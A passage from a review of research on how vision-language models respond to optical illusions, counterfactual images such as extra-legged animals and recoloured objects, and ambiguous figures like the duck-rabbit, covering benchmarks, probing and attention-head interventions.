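The model had to reply with one word from a list, such as "top", "bottom" or "same". Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) off and on. Every rung had three paraphrases, and Watanabe ran each prompt 16 times, for a total of 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers in each of the four settings, or 460,800 in all.

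### Two measures of the inducers' effect

The share of illusion answers is hard to interpret by itself. The words "Even so" invite an answer other than "same", and a model that has to name a side may simply prefer "top". For the two-sided figures, Watanabe therefore counts only the answers that name a side, pools the normal and reversed images, and calculates

D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

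Take an invented model that ignores the fins but prefers "top". It sees 100 normal Müller-Lyer figures, in which the fins favour the top line, and 100 reversed ones, in which they favour the bottom line. On each set it answers "top" 60 times, "bottom" 20 times and "same" 20 times. The normal figures alone would give 60/80 = 0.75, which looks like an illusion. On the reversed figures, however, the illusion side is "bottom", so the pooled result is

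D = (60 + 20) / (80 + 80) = 0.5

A second model has the same preference but also responds to the fins. It answers "top" 75 times and "bottom" 5 times on the normal figures, then "top" 30 times and "bottom" 50 times on the reversed ones. Its D is (75 + 50)/160 = 0.78. A D above 0.5 therefore means the answers follow the inducers, whichever side the model prefers.

Reversal can't do this for the yes-or-no figures, because the expected answer stays the same. For these, Watanabe subtracts the controls:

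Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share of the same answer on control images

A model that reports movement in 95% of the illusions and 95% of the controls gets a Δ of 0. Δ is weaker evidence than D because a model might answer differently on a control only because it no longer recognises the figure. Without its radiating lines, for example, the Hering figure is just a pair of straight lines.

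### What the two models answered

When asked what was actually the case, the models rarely gave the illusion answer. Haiku gave it 13% of the time without thinking and 3% with thinking, and Sonnet gave it less than 1% of the time in both settings. On control images with a real difference of 10%, Sonnet in both settings and Haiku with thinking picked the right side in at least 99% of calls, while Haiku without thinking did so in 77%. Poor visual perception therefore can't explain most of the results that follow.

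When the question was about how the picture looked, the illusion answers returned. They made up 71% to 89% of answers, depending on the setting, even after a prompt that stated the truth. Naming the illusion or its type did not reduce them. Only the warning at rung 1 reduced them, and the reduction was largest with thinking on.

For Sonnet with thinking, D averaged 0.81 at the neutral question and 0.85 after the truth, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.96. Eight of the thirteen two-sided figures in that average had a D of 0.98 or more, but the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal figures were at or just below 0.5. The table gives results at rung 6 for ten of the 25 illusions.

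| Illusion | Measure | Haiku | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet | Sonnet, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | D | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ebbinghaus | D | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checker shadow | D | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour contrast | D | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ponzo | D | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rotating snakes | D | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Hering | Δ | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
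| Munker-White | Δ | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Kanizsa triangle | Δ | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Ouchi pattern | Δ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Watanabe calls an effect stimulus-driven when the confidence interval for D lies wholly above 0.5 or the one for Δ lies wholly above 0. By this standard, 16 of the 25 illusions had a stimulus-driven effect for Sonnet with thinking and 13 for Sonnet without. For Haiku, the counts were 14 with thinking and 6 without. If there were no stimulus-driven effects, fewer than one of the 25 illusions should meet the standard by chance.

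Sonnet scored 0.50 on the Ponzo figure, as would a model that named the same bar every time. A model would do this if it had learned that "the upper bar looks longer" and gave that answer regardless of which way the lines converge. The drawings may also have been too weak to fool anybody, since Watanabe collected no human data that could rule this out.

Haiku without thinking had an average D of 0.55, and Watanabe concludes that its answers did not follow the inducers. But its D after the truth was 0.99 for the Shepard tables, two identical tabletops that look different in shape, and 0.01 for colour contrast, in which a patch's surroundings shift its apparent colour. A D of 0.01 means that it nearly always chose the side opposite to the human one, which it could not do so reliably without responding to the surroundings.

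### When the shape of the figure is enough

For four of the yes-or-no figures, the models gave the illusion answer almost as often when the inducers were removed. One was the Fraser spiral, in which people see circles as a spiral because they are drawn as twisted cords. The models still called it a spiral when the cords had no twist. They also reported movement in control versions of the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, whose originals seem to move when people look at them. In the control for the Kanizsa triangle, the notches in the discs face outwards, so people see no triangle. The models reported one in 90% to 100% of calls, and Sonnet did so more often than on the original figure, which is why its Δ is negative.

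The Kanizsa answer can be defended, since three discs at the corners of a triangle do form a triangle of sorts, but that defence doesn't apply to the untwisted spiral. In a check before the main run, the illusion and its typical answer also appeared in the summaries of the models' thinking before the reply. The models seem to have recalled these answers.

The rotating snakes show both influences. In each of the four settings, at least 92% of answers described the control rings as rotating, although people see them as still and PredNet had predicted almost no motion in its own controls. The direction Haiku gave for the illusion images was unrelated to the order of light and dark segments, so this is a fifth figure that it answered from shape. Sonnet with thinking gave the direction that people would see, with a D of 0.99 at the neutral question. It may have used the figure's shape to answer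 that the rings turn, but it needed the details of the picture to give the direction.

### Telling the model something false

On rung −1, the prompt includes a false statement that one side is larger, always the side opposite the one the illusion makes look larger. The models still mostly chose the illusion side, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. This result is informative only if their answers normally follow such statements, so Watanabe also added false statements of this kind to the prompts for control images, choosing the side at random.

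Sonnet then agreed with the statement in 84% of the answers that named a side. It tended to accept the statement except when the inducers pointed the other way, which is good evidence that the inducers influenced its answers. The test is much weaker evidence for Haiku without thinking. On the control images, Haiku contradicted the statement 69% of the time, apparently because it treated "Even so" as a sign that the opposite was true. On the illusion images, the opposite of the statement is the illusion answer, so that habit alone would produce most of Haiku's apparent resistance.

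### Seeing it, or knowing how people describe it

The reversal rules out the simplest kind of memory, a fixed answer such as "the top line looks longer". Watanabe acknowledges that the data don't rule out a learned description such as "the line with outward fins looks longer". A model that had learned this would have to find the fins in the picture, but it would get a D of 1.00 even if the fins didn't affect its estimate of the lengths.

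The effect of thinking gives some support to the learned-rule explanation. On the neutral question, Haiku's D for the Müller-Lyer figure was 0.47 without thinking and 0.84 with it. If Haiku has the usual design, its encoder finishes processing the image before thinking starts, so thinking can't create a distortion in the encoder. Thinking could give the model time to find the fins and apply a learned rule about them, though it might also help the model report a distortion that was already there. Sonnet's D for this figure was 1.00 with or without thinking.

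The rules that models learn from descriptions can also be general, rather than tied to a particular figure. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* argues this using the little-known figure that no tested model could name. A short slanted line sits inside a circle at the lower left, and eleven dots run down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The average choice of the 131 people in the study fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six people chose correctly. Five VLMs also chose dots that were too low, and only 2 of their 299 answers named the top one. The researchers suggest that the models learned from people's descriptions and labels of images to reproduce a general human tendency to see nearly horizontal lines as flatter than they are.

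The study's design makes the models seem to agree with people more than they do. The right answer is at the end of the column, so any mistake is in the same direction as people's mistakes. On the error scale from 0 to 10, a model that always named the middle dot would score 5. People scored 4.15, and three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2.

The models also had to count from the bottom, and the two counts often disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 from the top and 4.0 from the bottom, but the fourth dot from the top is the eighth from the bottom. It may have been defaulting to a number around four rather than judging where the line pointed. Both of Gemini 3.5 Flash's counts indicated about the seventh dot from the top, so it is a better candidate for a real bias. The researchers recommend repeating the test with the correct dot in the middle.

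### Colour illusions in realistic scenes

Gradually varying the inducers, the parts of a picture that cause the illusion, is one way to tell whether a model is applying a learned rule or perceiving a distortion. A simple verbal rule applies fully or not at all, whereas human illusions get stronger or weaker as the inducers change. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) varied the inducers this way in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, using pictures that look nothing like the textbook figures.

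Their dataset has 19,000 images, half of them illusions. For most, a program laid out coloured patches or stripes, and an image generator turned the layout into a realistic scene. In a contrast illusion, for example, two identical green walls look different because one stands against a brighter background. The rest are photographs under a colour filter, such as one of a sports uniform that looks red although the picture contains no red pixels. Five people judged each image, which counted as an illusion only if most of them were fooled.

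Mao and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5, an open model, with people. Both made more errors on contrast illusions when the patches were closer in colour to their background, and more errors on stripe illusions when there were more stripes. A human-like effect would produce this graded pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive because the comparison uses error rates. A patch that blends into its background is also harder to find, and a model that can't find it will make more mistakes of every kind.

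How human-like the errors were depends on the illusion. When the question asked for pixel values, LLaVA-1.5 gave these answers:

| Illusion | Matches people | Matches pixels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 41.2% | 35.4% | 23.4% |
| Stripe | 35.2% | 30.3% | 34.5% |
| Filter | 67.8% | 20.0% | 12.2% |

The contrast and stripe questions had three options. The stripe answers are close to chance, and the contrast answers lean only mildly towards the human one. The filter result is much stronger because the model had to name the colour freely. Both people and LLaVA-1.5 were fooled least by pictures of single objects and most by complex scenes, which fits better with judging a colour against its surroundings than with guessing each object's usual colour.

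Asking for "human perception" instead of "pixel values" barely changed any of these numbers, whereas a similar change of wording almost eliminated the illusion answers on Watanabe's ladder. This may be partly because Mao and colleagues first trained the models in their main experiment to compare colours using only images without illusions, with one of the two phrases attached at random. Both phrases have the same answer on such images, so this training did not teach the models to tell them apart. LLaVA-1.5 learned the distinction when the team later trained it on illusions where the two phrases had different answers. On contrast illusions, its answers then matched the pixels 83.9% of the time when it was asked about pixels, and matched human perception 79.0% of the time when it was asked about perception.

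They also trained networks without language to decide which of two rectangles was darker. These networks scored above 95% on ordinary images and lower on illusions, which suggests that the effect doesn't require language. But the training set again left out every image that fools people, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar combinations of colours.

### How recall and the picture can both matter

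Mao and colleagues give one example in which the same illusion produced both kinds of answer. GPT-4o recognised a famous grey-square illusion from the web and said that the squares were the same. When shown a newly generated version with the same grey, it gave the illusion answer. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can recall the fact about a familiar figure and rely on the picture when the figure is unfamiliar.

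The results from the ladder still seem to clash with those of Sun and colleagues, whose models went on calling Müller-Lyer lines equal when one was plainly longer. But the two studies tested different models and asked different questions. Sun and colleagues asked whether the lines were the same, whereas Watanabe asked on most rungs how they look. Most importantly, Sun and colleagues changed the line lengths within the famous figure, while Watanabe swapped the inducers and left the lengths unchanged.

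A single model could produce both sets of results by recalling the standard answer to each question. When asked how the Müller-Lyer lines look, it would find the outward fins and name that line, giving it a D of 1.00, as Sonnet 5.5 had. When asked which line is actually longer, it would answer "same", which is right for every illusion on the ladder because the compared things are always the same. It would still answer "same" if one line were much longer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always did in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

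So the near absence of illusion answers at rung 2 doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 measured anything. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images, which had no fins to prompt the textbook answer. The missing test is a fake illusion on the same ladder, with the fins in place and one line really longer. Lengthening that line in small steps would also show how much real difference cancels the fins' effect on the "looks longer" answer. Psychologists measure the strength of the illusion in people the same way. Watanabe's drawing program is public and takes the sizes as settings, so the images would be easy to make.

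## Where prior knowledge overrides the image inside the model

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 called clearly unequal Müller-Lyer lines equal, its language model may not have received the lengths in a usable form, or it may have received them and given the textbook answer anyway. Both failures produce the same reply, but they need different fixes. The first needs a better encoder or a larger image, and the second needs a change in how the language model weighs the information it receives.

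Most research on this question uses counterfactual images, such as a blue strawberry or a five-legged dog, instead of illusions. In these images, a strong prior conflicts with something that people can plainly see.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and then add a leg. After checking the results by hand, they kept one clear picture for each of 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five) and produced it in three sizes, making 273 images in all. They gave the models two prompts, "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", neither of which hinted at a number.

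The models gave the right number of legs for the altered animals 2.12% of the time. GPT-4.1 did best, at 9.52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were never right. The animal's usual number of legs made up 94.14% of all answers and about 96% of the wrong ones. In a study with 78 volunteers, those who saw each altered animal for two seconds were right 94% of the time, and even those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time.

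The full benchmark also covers logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, illusions and patterned grids. The five models averaged 17.05% across all seven subjects. GPT-5, released later in 2025, scored 30.72% overall but only 4.76% on legs.

On six classic illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures, the five models averaged 50.87%. This near-chance average combines 78.02% on the original figures with 23.74% on altered ones in which the correct answer was the opposite. GPT-4.1 scored 92% on the originals and 5% on the altered figures. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the altered figures (66%) than on the originals (43%). As in VI-Probe, a habit of answering "same" would explain much of this pattern, and Vo and colleagues had no controls without inducers to rule it out.

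In a check of their prior knowledge, all five models identified every subject in 66 unaltered images and gave every number correctly. This shows that they could recognise a puma and recall that pumas have four legs, but not that they could count the legs, because recognition and memory are enough to answer correctly.

### What a linear probe can find

To find out whether an encoder registers the extra leg, Vo and colleagues used linear probing. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers that a network produces for an image, while the network itself stays unchanged. If h is the list of numbers, the probe answers "five legs" when

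w · h + b > 0

where the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. Such a simple rule can do little counting of its own. If it succeeds, the difference between four and five legs must already be fairly easy to read from h.

The team probed a small version of the open model LLaVA-OneVision. They trained each probe on 5,598 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and tested it on 696 others. They then repeated the test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

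| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own reply | 49.71% | 65.52% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The result supports the claim about the encoder better than the claim about the language model. The fair comparison for the 95.26% is the small model's own 49.71%, which it got by answering "four" nearly every time. The 2.12% from the main test is not comparable because it came from five much larger models that could answer with any number.

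Common knowledge gives the model no reason to expect four rectangles in a drawing, yet it counted them correctly only 66% of the time, while a probe could be right almost always. Some of its errors with legs may therefore come from a general failure to use counts, rather than from prior knowledge overriding them.

The pictures of five-legged animals had gone through an extra editing step, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of editing rather than the fifth leg. Pictures of four-legged animals with some other edit, such as an added collar, would test this.

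Even if the probe does detect the leg count, the language model may be unable to. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples to find the right combination of numbers, but the language model could use that combination only if its own training had taught it to. The team also averaged the numbers over many positions before probing, so the count could remain in the visual tokens, even in the last layer, without reaching the position from which the model writes its answer.

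Comparing a model's failures with its successes avoids some of these problems. If weak encoding causes the errors, the encoding should be weaker when the model is wrong. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this on ten open models with 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. Probes on early layers recovered the pictured colour about equally well whether the model then named that colour or the object's usual one. This is good evidence that most of these colour errors arise after encoding. The result may not apply to extra legs, because an extra leg is a thin part among similar parts, while a colour fills the whole object.

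### Evidence of weak seeing

Models also fail when they have no familiar fact to rely on. In 2025, Tangtartharakul and Storrs gave three leading models 51 tests of the kind clinicians and researchers use to assess human vision. The models recognised objects well, but on many tests of simpler visual abilities they scored far enough below healthy adults to count as clinically impaired. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores are out of date.

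The patterned grids in the benchmark by Vo and colleagues support the same conclusion, and no model could have memorised them because the team invented them. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The five models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.44% of the time, and 56% of their errors matched the number that would have fit the pattern. Either the models form expectations from the picture itself, or they mix up neighbouring cells.

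Small details were harder as well. The models answered correctly for 17.57% of altered shoe logos but only 0.44% of altered car badges, which take up much less of the picture. Resolution alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The AllSpark team got one model to count shoe stripes correctly by enlarging the photograph, but in the benchmark, tripling the width of the images raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%.

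### Models from 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, repeated the counting test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families. They made 554 pairs of pictures with an image generator and checked them by hand. One picture in each pair is ordinary and the other has an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The model chooses from four numbers, including the usual count and the count in the altered picture.

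The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, though each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

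These scores are far higher than the 2.12% on legs, but they are weak evidence of progress. A giraffe with five heads is much easier to notice than a dog with one extra leg, and the researchers turned off reasoning for the main test. Testing current models on the original leg pictures would be more informative.

The models' errors depend heavily on prior knowledge. When asked about altered pictures, the models chose the usual count in 39.1% of answers and another wrong number in 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would make it a third. The models chose the usual count more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there were extra parts (22–36%).

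Accuracy on altered pictures also fell as the number of parts rose, from 69% with two parts to 20% with seven or more. On ordinary pictures, it did not decline with the count, which is what one would expect if the models were mostly remembering those counts.

The model seems to use its prior knowledge when it recognises the subject in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in the questions with "animal", and scores barely changed. Vo and colleagues had tried the reverse with o4-mini, adding names to neutral questions, and its average accuracy fell by 7 points. Most of that drop came from chess pieces, where accuracy fell from 44% to 16%, while adding names made no difference for animals.

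The two studies found different effects of model size. In Vo and colleagues' tests of open models, the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. In CounterCount, larger models generally did better on the altered pictures, although larger versions of Gemma 3 did worse. A larger model may have both stronger priors and better vision, and which matters more could depend on the pictures.

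Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways to shift the answers towards the picture:

- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points.
- A warning that some images were digitally altered also raised it by 4.3 points.
- Reasoning before answering raised it by 3.8 points in the four models they tried.
- Increasing the model's attention to the relevant parts raised it by 3.3 points in the 14 open models.

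Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws information from some positions in its input into others. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the relevant parts of its input 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it was wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the evidence is present in the models but underused. Raising attention produced a gain of 3.3 points, which supports their interpretation for a few pictures. But the gap between ordinary and altered pictures is 42 points, and the 3.3-point gain is probably a generous estimate, because the team tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. Too little attention to the relevant parts can therefore explain only a small part of the failure, at least as far as this method can correct it.

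### Conflicts that the image wins

Unlike in the tests with leg pictures, models often answer colour questions from the image rather than from memory. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured 575 objects and asked three open models questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" LLaVA-NeXT was right 82.09% of the time on ordinary pictures and 81.74% on recoloured ones. The other two models' accuracy fell by 1.6 and 4.2 points.

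They also asked "What color are most strawberries?", which can be answered without the picture. A recoloured picture cut LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on this question from 84.17% to 37.91%, because the model often named the colour in the picture. Here the image overrode the model's knowledge. The result plausibly differs from the leg test because a model can read a colour from almost any part of a strawberry, but has to find and separate each leg to count them.

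Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, argue that models follow the image by default and that answering from knowledge requires an extra mechanism. They searched for this mechanism in five open models among the attention heads, small units that move information between positions, and identified fewer than 5% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Switching off the important ones changed 68–96% of correct answers about an object's usual colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of correct answers about its colour in the picture.

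This doesn't fully explain why a model gives the usual answer when someone asks about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had answered both questions correctly, so they left out that kind of error. They acknowledge that the heads they found may partly carry out the instruction in the word "usually". When they searched for heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, switching off the heads they found changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture.

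### Changing the answer from inside

If a model has encoded the evidence but fails to use it, an intervention inside the language model should be able to recover the right answer. Several teams have tried different interventions.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal state as it processes an input. To compute it, they recorded the state after the "this" question and after the "most" question, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the difference over many pictures. Adding the vector pushes the model towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards general knowledge.

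In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired images of odd scenes with unfinished sentences. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the text "The wolf is howling at the". They found 20 attention heads that favoured the usual word ("moon") and 20 that favoured the pictured one ("sun"), then strengthened one group's attention while weakening the other's.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used the same scenes to study eleven open models. In each model, they strengthened or removed the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the answer shown in the image.

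| Study | Intervention | Towards the image | Towards stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Steering vector | Changed 90–94% of selected colour answers and 67–86% of size answers | Changed 46–57% and 28–52% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Reweighted heads in LLaVA-NeXT | Knowledge-based answers fell from 27% to 16% | They rose from 27% to 74% |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Steering in early layers | Improved accuracy by at most 3.8% | Not the aim |
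| Vankadaru and DuTell | Strengthened or removed 20 heads | Won back 12–33% of overridden images | Reversed 2–25% of image-based answers |

The steering results of Golovanevsky and colleagues look much the strongest, but they applied the vectors only to questions the model had first got wrong, so the percentages don't show how many correct answers the same steering would make wrong. Their vector also comes from the difference between two questions, so it may work partly by making the model answer a question about "this" when it was asked about "most". That would be a way to control the model, but not evidence that it had been suppressing information from the image.

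The gains are smaller in the studies by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues and by Vankadaru and DuTell. In Vankadaru and DuTell's study, prior knowledge still overrode at least two thirds of the images it had originally overridden. The evidence in those images may have been too weak to recover, or the model may have needed changes beyond 20 heads.

Ortu and colleagues also disagree with Vankadaru and DuTell about what the heads do. Ortu and colleagues cut their picture-favouring heads' attention to the image, and the models did just as well at detecting whether ordinary objects were present. They conclude that the heads matter specifically when the picture conflicts with the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell found the same heads at work when the two agreed, and they describe the route as the model's ordinary way of processing images. Both findings could hold if other heads can take over on easy questions.

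Swapping internal states between two pictures shows more clearly how colour information moves through the model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues gave models a picture of a blue banana and, partway through the network, replaced the internal states with those from a picture of a yellow banana. Replacing the states at every position changed 60–84% of the answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last position, from which the model writes its answer, changed 0–1%. In most models, replacing the visual tokens alone had nearly the full effect, so the colour information was evidently still in those tokens at that depth. Vankadaru and DuTell found that it reaches the last position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, which may explain why replacing that position earlier has almost no effect.

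### How clarity and expectation combine

Weak seeing and a strong prior need not be competing explanations. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred their pictures by various amounts, or added noise, and measured how often each model still gave the pictured answer. They measured the prior by asking the same question without a picture. Their model of the results is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a log τ − bπ + c

where P is the probability that the image wins, τ is the clarity of the image, π is the strength of the prior compared with the average, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each VLM. For a blur of σ pixels, τ = 1/(1 + σ²), so an untouched image has a τ of 1 and a log τ of 0.

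For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. A blur of 3 pixels gives τ = 0.1, which lowers the left-hand side by 0.31 × 2.30 = 0.71. If the model's answer would have followed the clear image 73% of the time, it should follow the blurred one about 57% of the time. Strengthening the prior by 0.71/0.22 = 3.2 units would have the same effect.

Both effects were reliable in ten of the eleven models, and in most tests neither changed the size of the other. Prior knowledge therefore overrides a blurred picture more often than a clear one even when the prior is weak, and a strong prior has more influence than a weak one even when the picture is clear. But the two effects together explained only 3–10% of the variation in results on new pictures, so most of what determines the result in a single case is still unknown.

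The evidence for the pictured answer comes mainly from the object that contradicts prior knowledge, such as an eagle on a pirate's shoulder instead of a parrot. Blurring such objects reduced the models' preference for the pictured answer, whereas turning an equal area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. But sharpening the object or raising its contrast never improved the results by more than a point, and cropping the picture to the object made most models worse, by up to 13 points.

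Vo and colleagues got the opposite result. Removing backgrounds raised average accuracy in their benchmark from 17.05% to 38.14%. The difference in results may come from the tasks. A model can count stripes without seeing the rest of the shoe, but it may need to see the pirate to complete a sentence about what is on his shoulder.

Vankadaru and DuTell also ran the blurring tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The clearer the image, the more often all three models answered from it rather than from prior knowledge. Nobody outside the companies can inspect or alter the internal states of these models, so the evidence about attention heads and layers comes entirely from open models, most of them much smaller.

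## Ambiguous figures: how one reading is chosen

An ambiguous figure supports two answers by itself, unlike a picture of a blue banana, where the image supports one answer and prior knowledge supports another. The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a head with two long projections that can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. The Necker cube is a wire-frame cube that a viewer may see from above or from below, and Rubin's vase can be a vase or two faces in profile. Researchers ask which reading a model reports, what makes it report the other one, and whether it represents both readings before it answers.

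### How people see these figures

People usually see one reading at a time. As they keep looking, the two readings alternate at moments that seem random. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, review several possible causes. The neural connections that produce one reading may tire and let the other take over. Random brain activity or small cues in the drawing may also favor one reading. Attention and motivation also influence which reading people see, and people have some control over it.

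*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which turning the duck-rabbit slightly, or looking at a different part of it, changed what people reported seeing. Expectations matter too. In a 1993 study, more people saw a rabbit at Easter than in October. When a figure disappears and comes back, what people see can depend on what they saw before it disappeared.

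People find it hard to see both readings of an ambiguous figure at once. Many people shown two identical duck-rabbits side by side can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, though the phrase "duck eats rabbit" helps them do so.

### Why asking again is not switching

A person who keeps looking at a figure moves their eyes and adapts to what they see, whereas a typical VLM encodes a still image once and uses the same encoding however long its answer is. Two runs can still produce different answers, because the software usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. If "duck" has a probability of 80% and "rabbit" 20%, about one answer in five will be "rabbit", even though the encoding is the same. According to Takatsuki and colleagues, a model told to look again or to reason for longer may re-evaluate the picture, but it does so from that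 same encoding.

Repeated answers can also hide ambiguity. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that a model's answers hardly vary between runs when its encoding of an unclear image is overconfident. Changing the question as well as the image, as some methods do, makes the answers vary mostly with the wording, so Ta and colleagues change only the image. They make small changes to it, group the answers by meaning, and measure how widely the groups differ. By this reasoning, a model that answers "duck" a hundred times in a row might still answer "rabbit" after a small change to the image.

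A model that can crop or zoom while it works is more like a person who keeps looking, because it can collect new evidence from the same picture. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest testing DeepEyes, an open model of this kind. They also propose showing a model the duck-rabbit at a series of angles, turning it first clockwise and then anticlockwise. If the model's answer changed at a different angle in each direction, earlier views would be influencing later ones, as they do in people.

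### Default readings and the words for them

In 2024, Panagopoulou and colleagues built what was then the largest set of ambiguous figures for testing VLMs. They collected 29 figures and altered each in 121 ways by changing its brightness, tint, resolution or orientation, producing 3,509 pictures. They tested twelve models from six families. Three were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures to captions but writes no text, and the other nine could write descriptions.

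To compare the nine writing models on one scale, the researchers gave each model the picture and two captions and calculated

P(duck) = e^(−L_duck) / (e^(−L_duck) + e^(−L_rabbit))

where L is the loss, which is higher the less likely the model finds the words of that caption. With losses of 1 for "duck" and 2 for "rabbit", P(duck) is 0.73.

Most models favoured one reading of most figures. Averaged over the twelve models, the probability was 64% for two faces in Rubin's vase, 62% for a Necker cube seen from above, 61% for the duck and 51% for the young woman in a drawing that can also show an old one. These averages are fairly close to 50% partly because some models favoured opposite readings. When the models wrote free descriptions, the preferences for faces and ducks were stronger, and most descriptions gave one reading or none.

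Changing an image's brightness, tint or resolution had little effect on most models. Rotating it had a much larger effect, and changing the words for the two readings could matter even more. With synonyms in the captions, the average for the duck reading rose from 61% to 81% and for the young woman from 51% to 78%. The largest change was for a figure that can be seen as a grimacing face or a beggar, where the average for the face rose from 26% to 94%. Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest this was because "panhandler", their synonym for "beggar", is an unfamiliar word. Changing the prompt around the captions had little effect on the averages but greatly changed some models' results.

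One study concludes that what the language model has learned from text strongly influences how a VLM reads an ambiguous picture. The best evidence comes from comparing models that share parts. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two related systems, had closely matching preferences when both used the language model Flan-T5 (correlation 0.96). Versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same pictures and captions but with different language models agreed much less (correlations 0.41 and 0.52).

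However, the method may exaggerate the importance of the language model. A rare word such as "panhandler" raises the loss of its caption whatever the picture shows, so a shared preference for certain words would make two models agree on the score even if they processed the picture differently. Most models also had similar preferences when the researchers increased the brightness or tint until the picture was a single colour, and those preferences can only have come from the captions.

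Two other results should be treated with caution. The three versions of CLIP had identical preferences on the unaltered figures, although they differed in training data or patch size. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared architecture, but separately trained networks hardly ever agree exactly, so a mistake in the code seems more likely. The comparison with people is also weak, because only three students judged most of the figures. They saw the Necker cube from above in 11% of their judgements, although the paper says that experience of seeing cubes from above influences how people first see the figure.

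A comparison using eight versions of Rubin's vase is more informative, since 70 people had judged the same images in an earlier study. People favoured the faces in two versions where the profiles differed from each other, and the vase in two where the faces merged into a continuous background. The models also favoured the faces in the first two, but they favoured them just as much in two versions with matching profiles, and they never favoured the vase where people did. They seem to have preferred faces in general rather than responding to the layout as people do.

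*What Do VLMs See?* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents AmbiBench, a much larger collection of 2,238 ambiguous images. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) reports that the same team also strengthened a set of "perceptual-switch" attention heads in InternVL3-2B, a small open model, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 42%. The gain is evidence that these heads affect how the model handles ambiguity, but more than half of its answers were still wrong. Accuracy on ambiguous images also depends on which readings the benchmark accepts.

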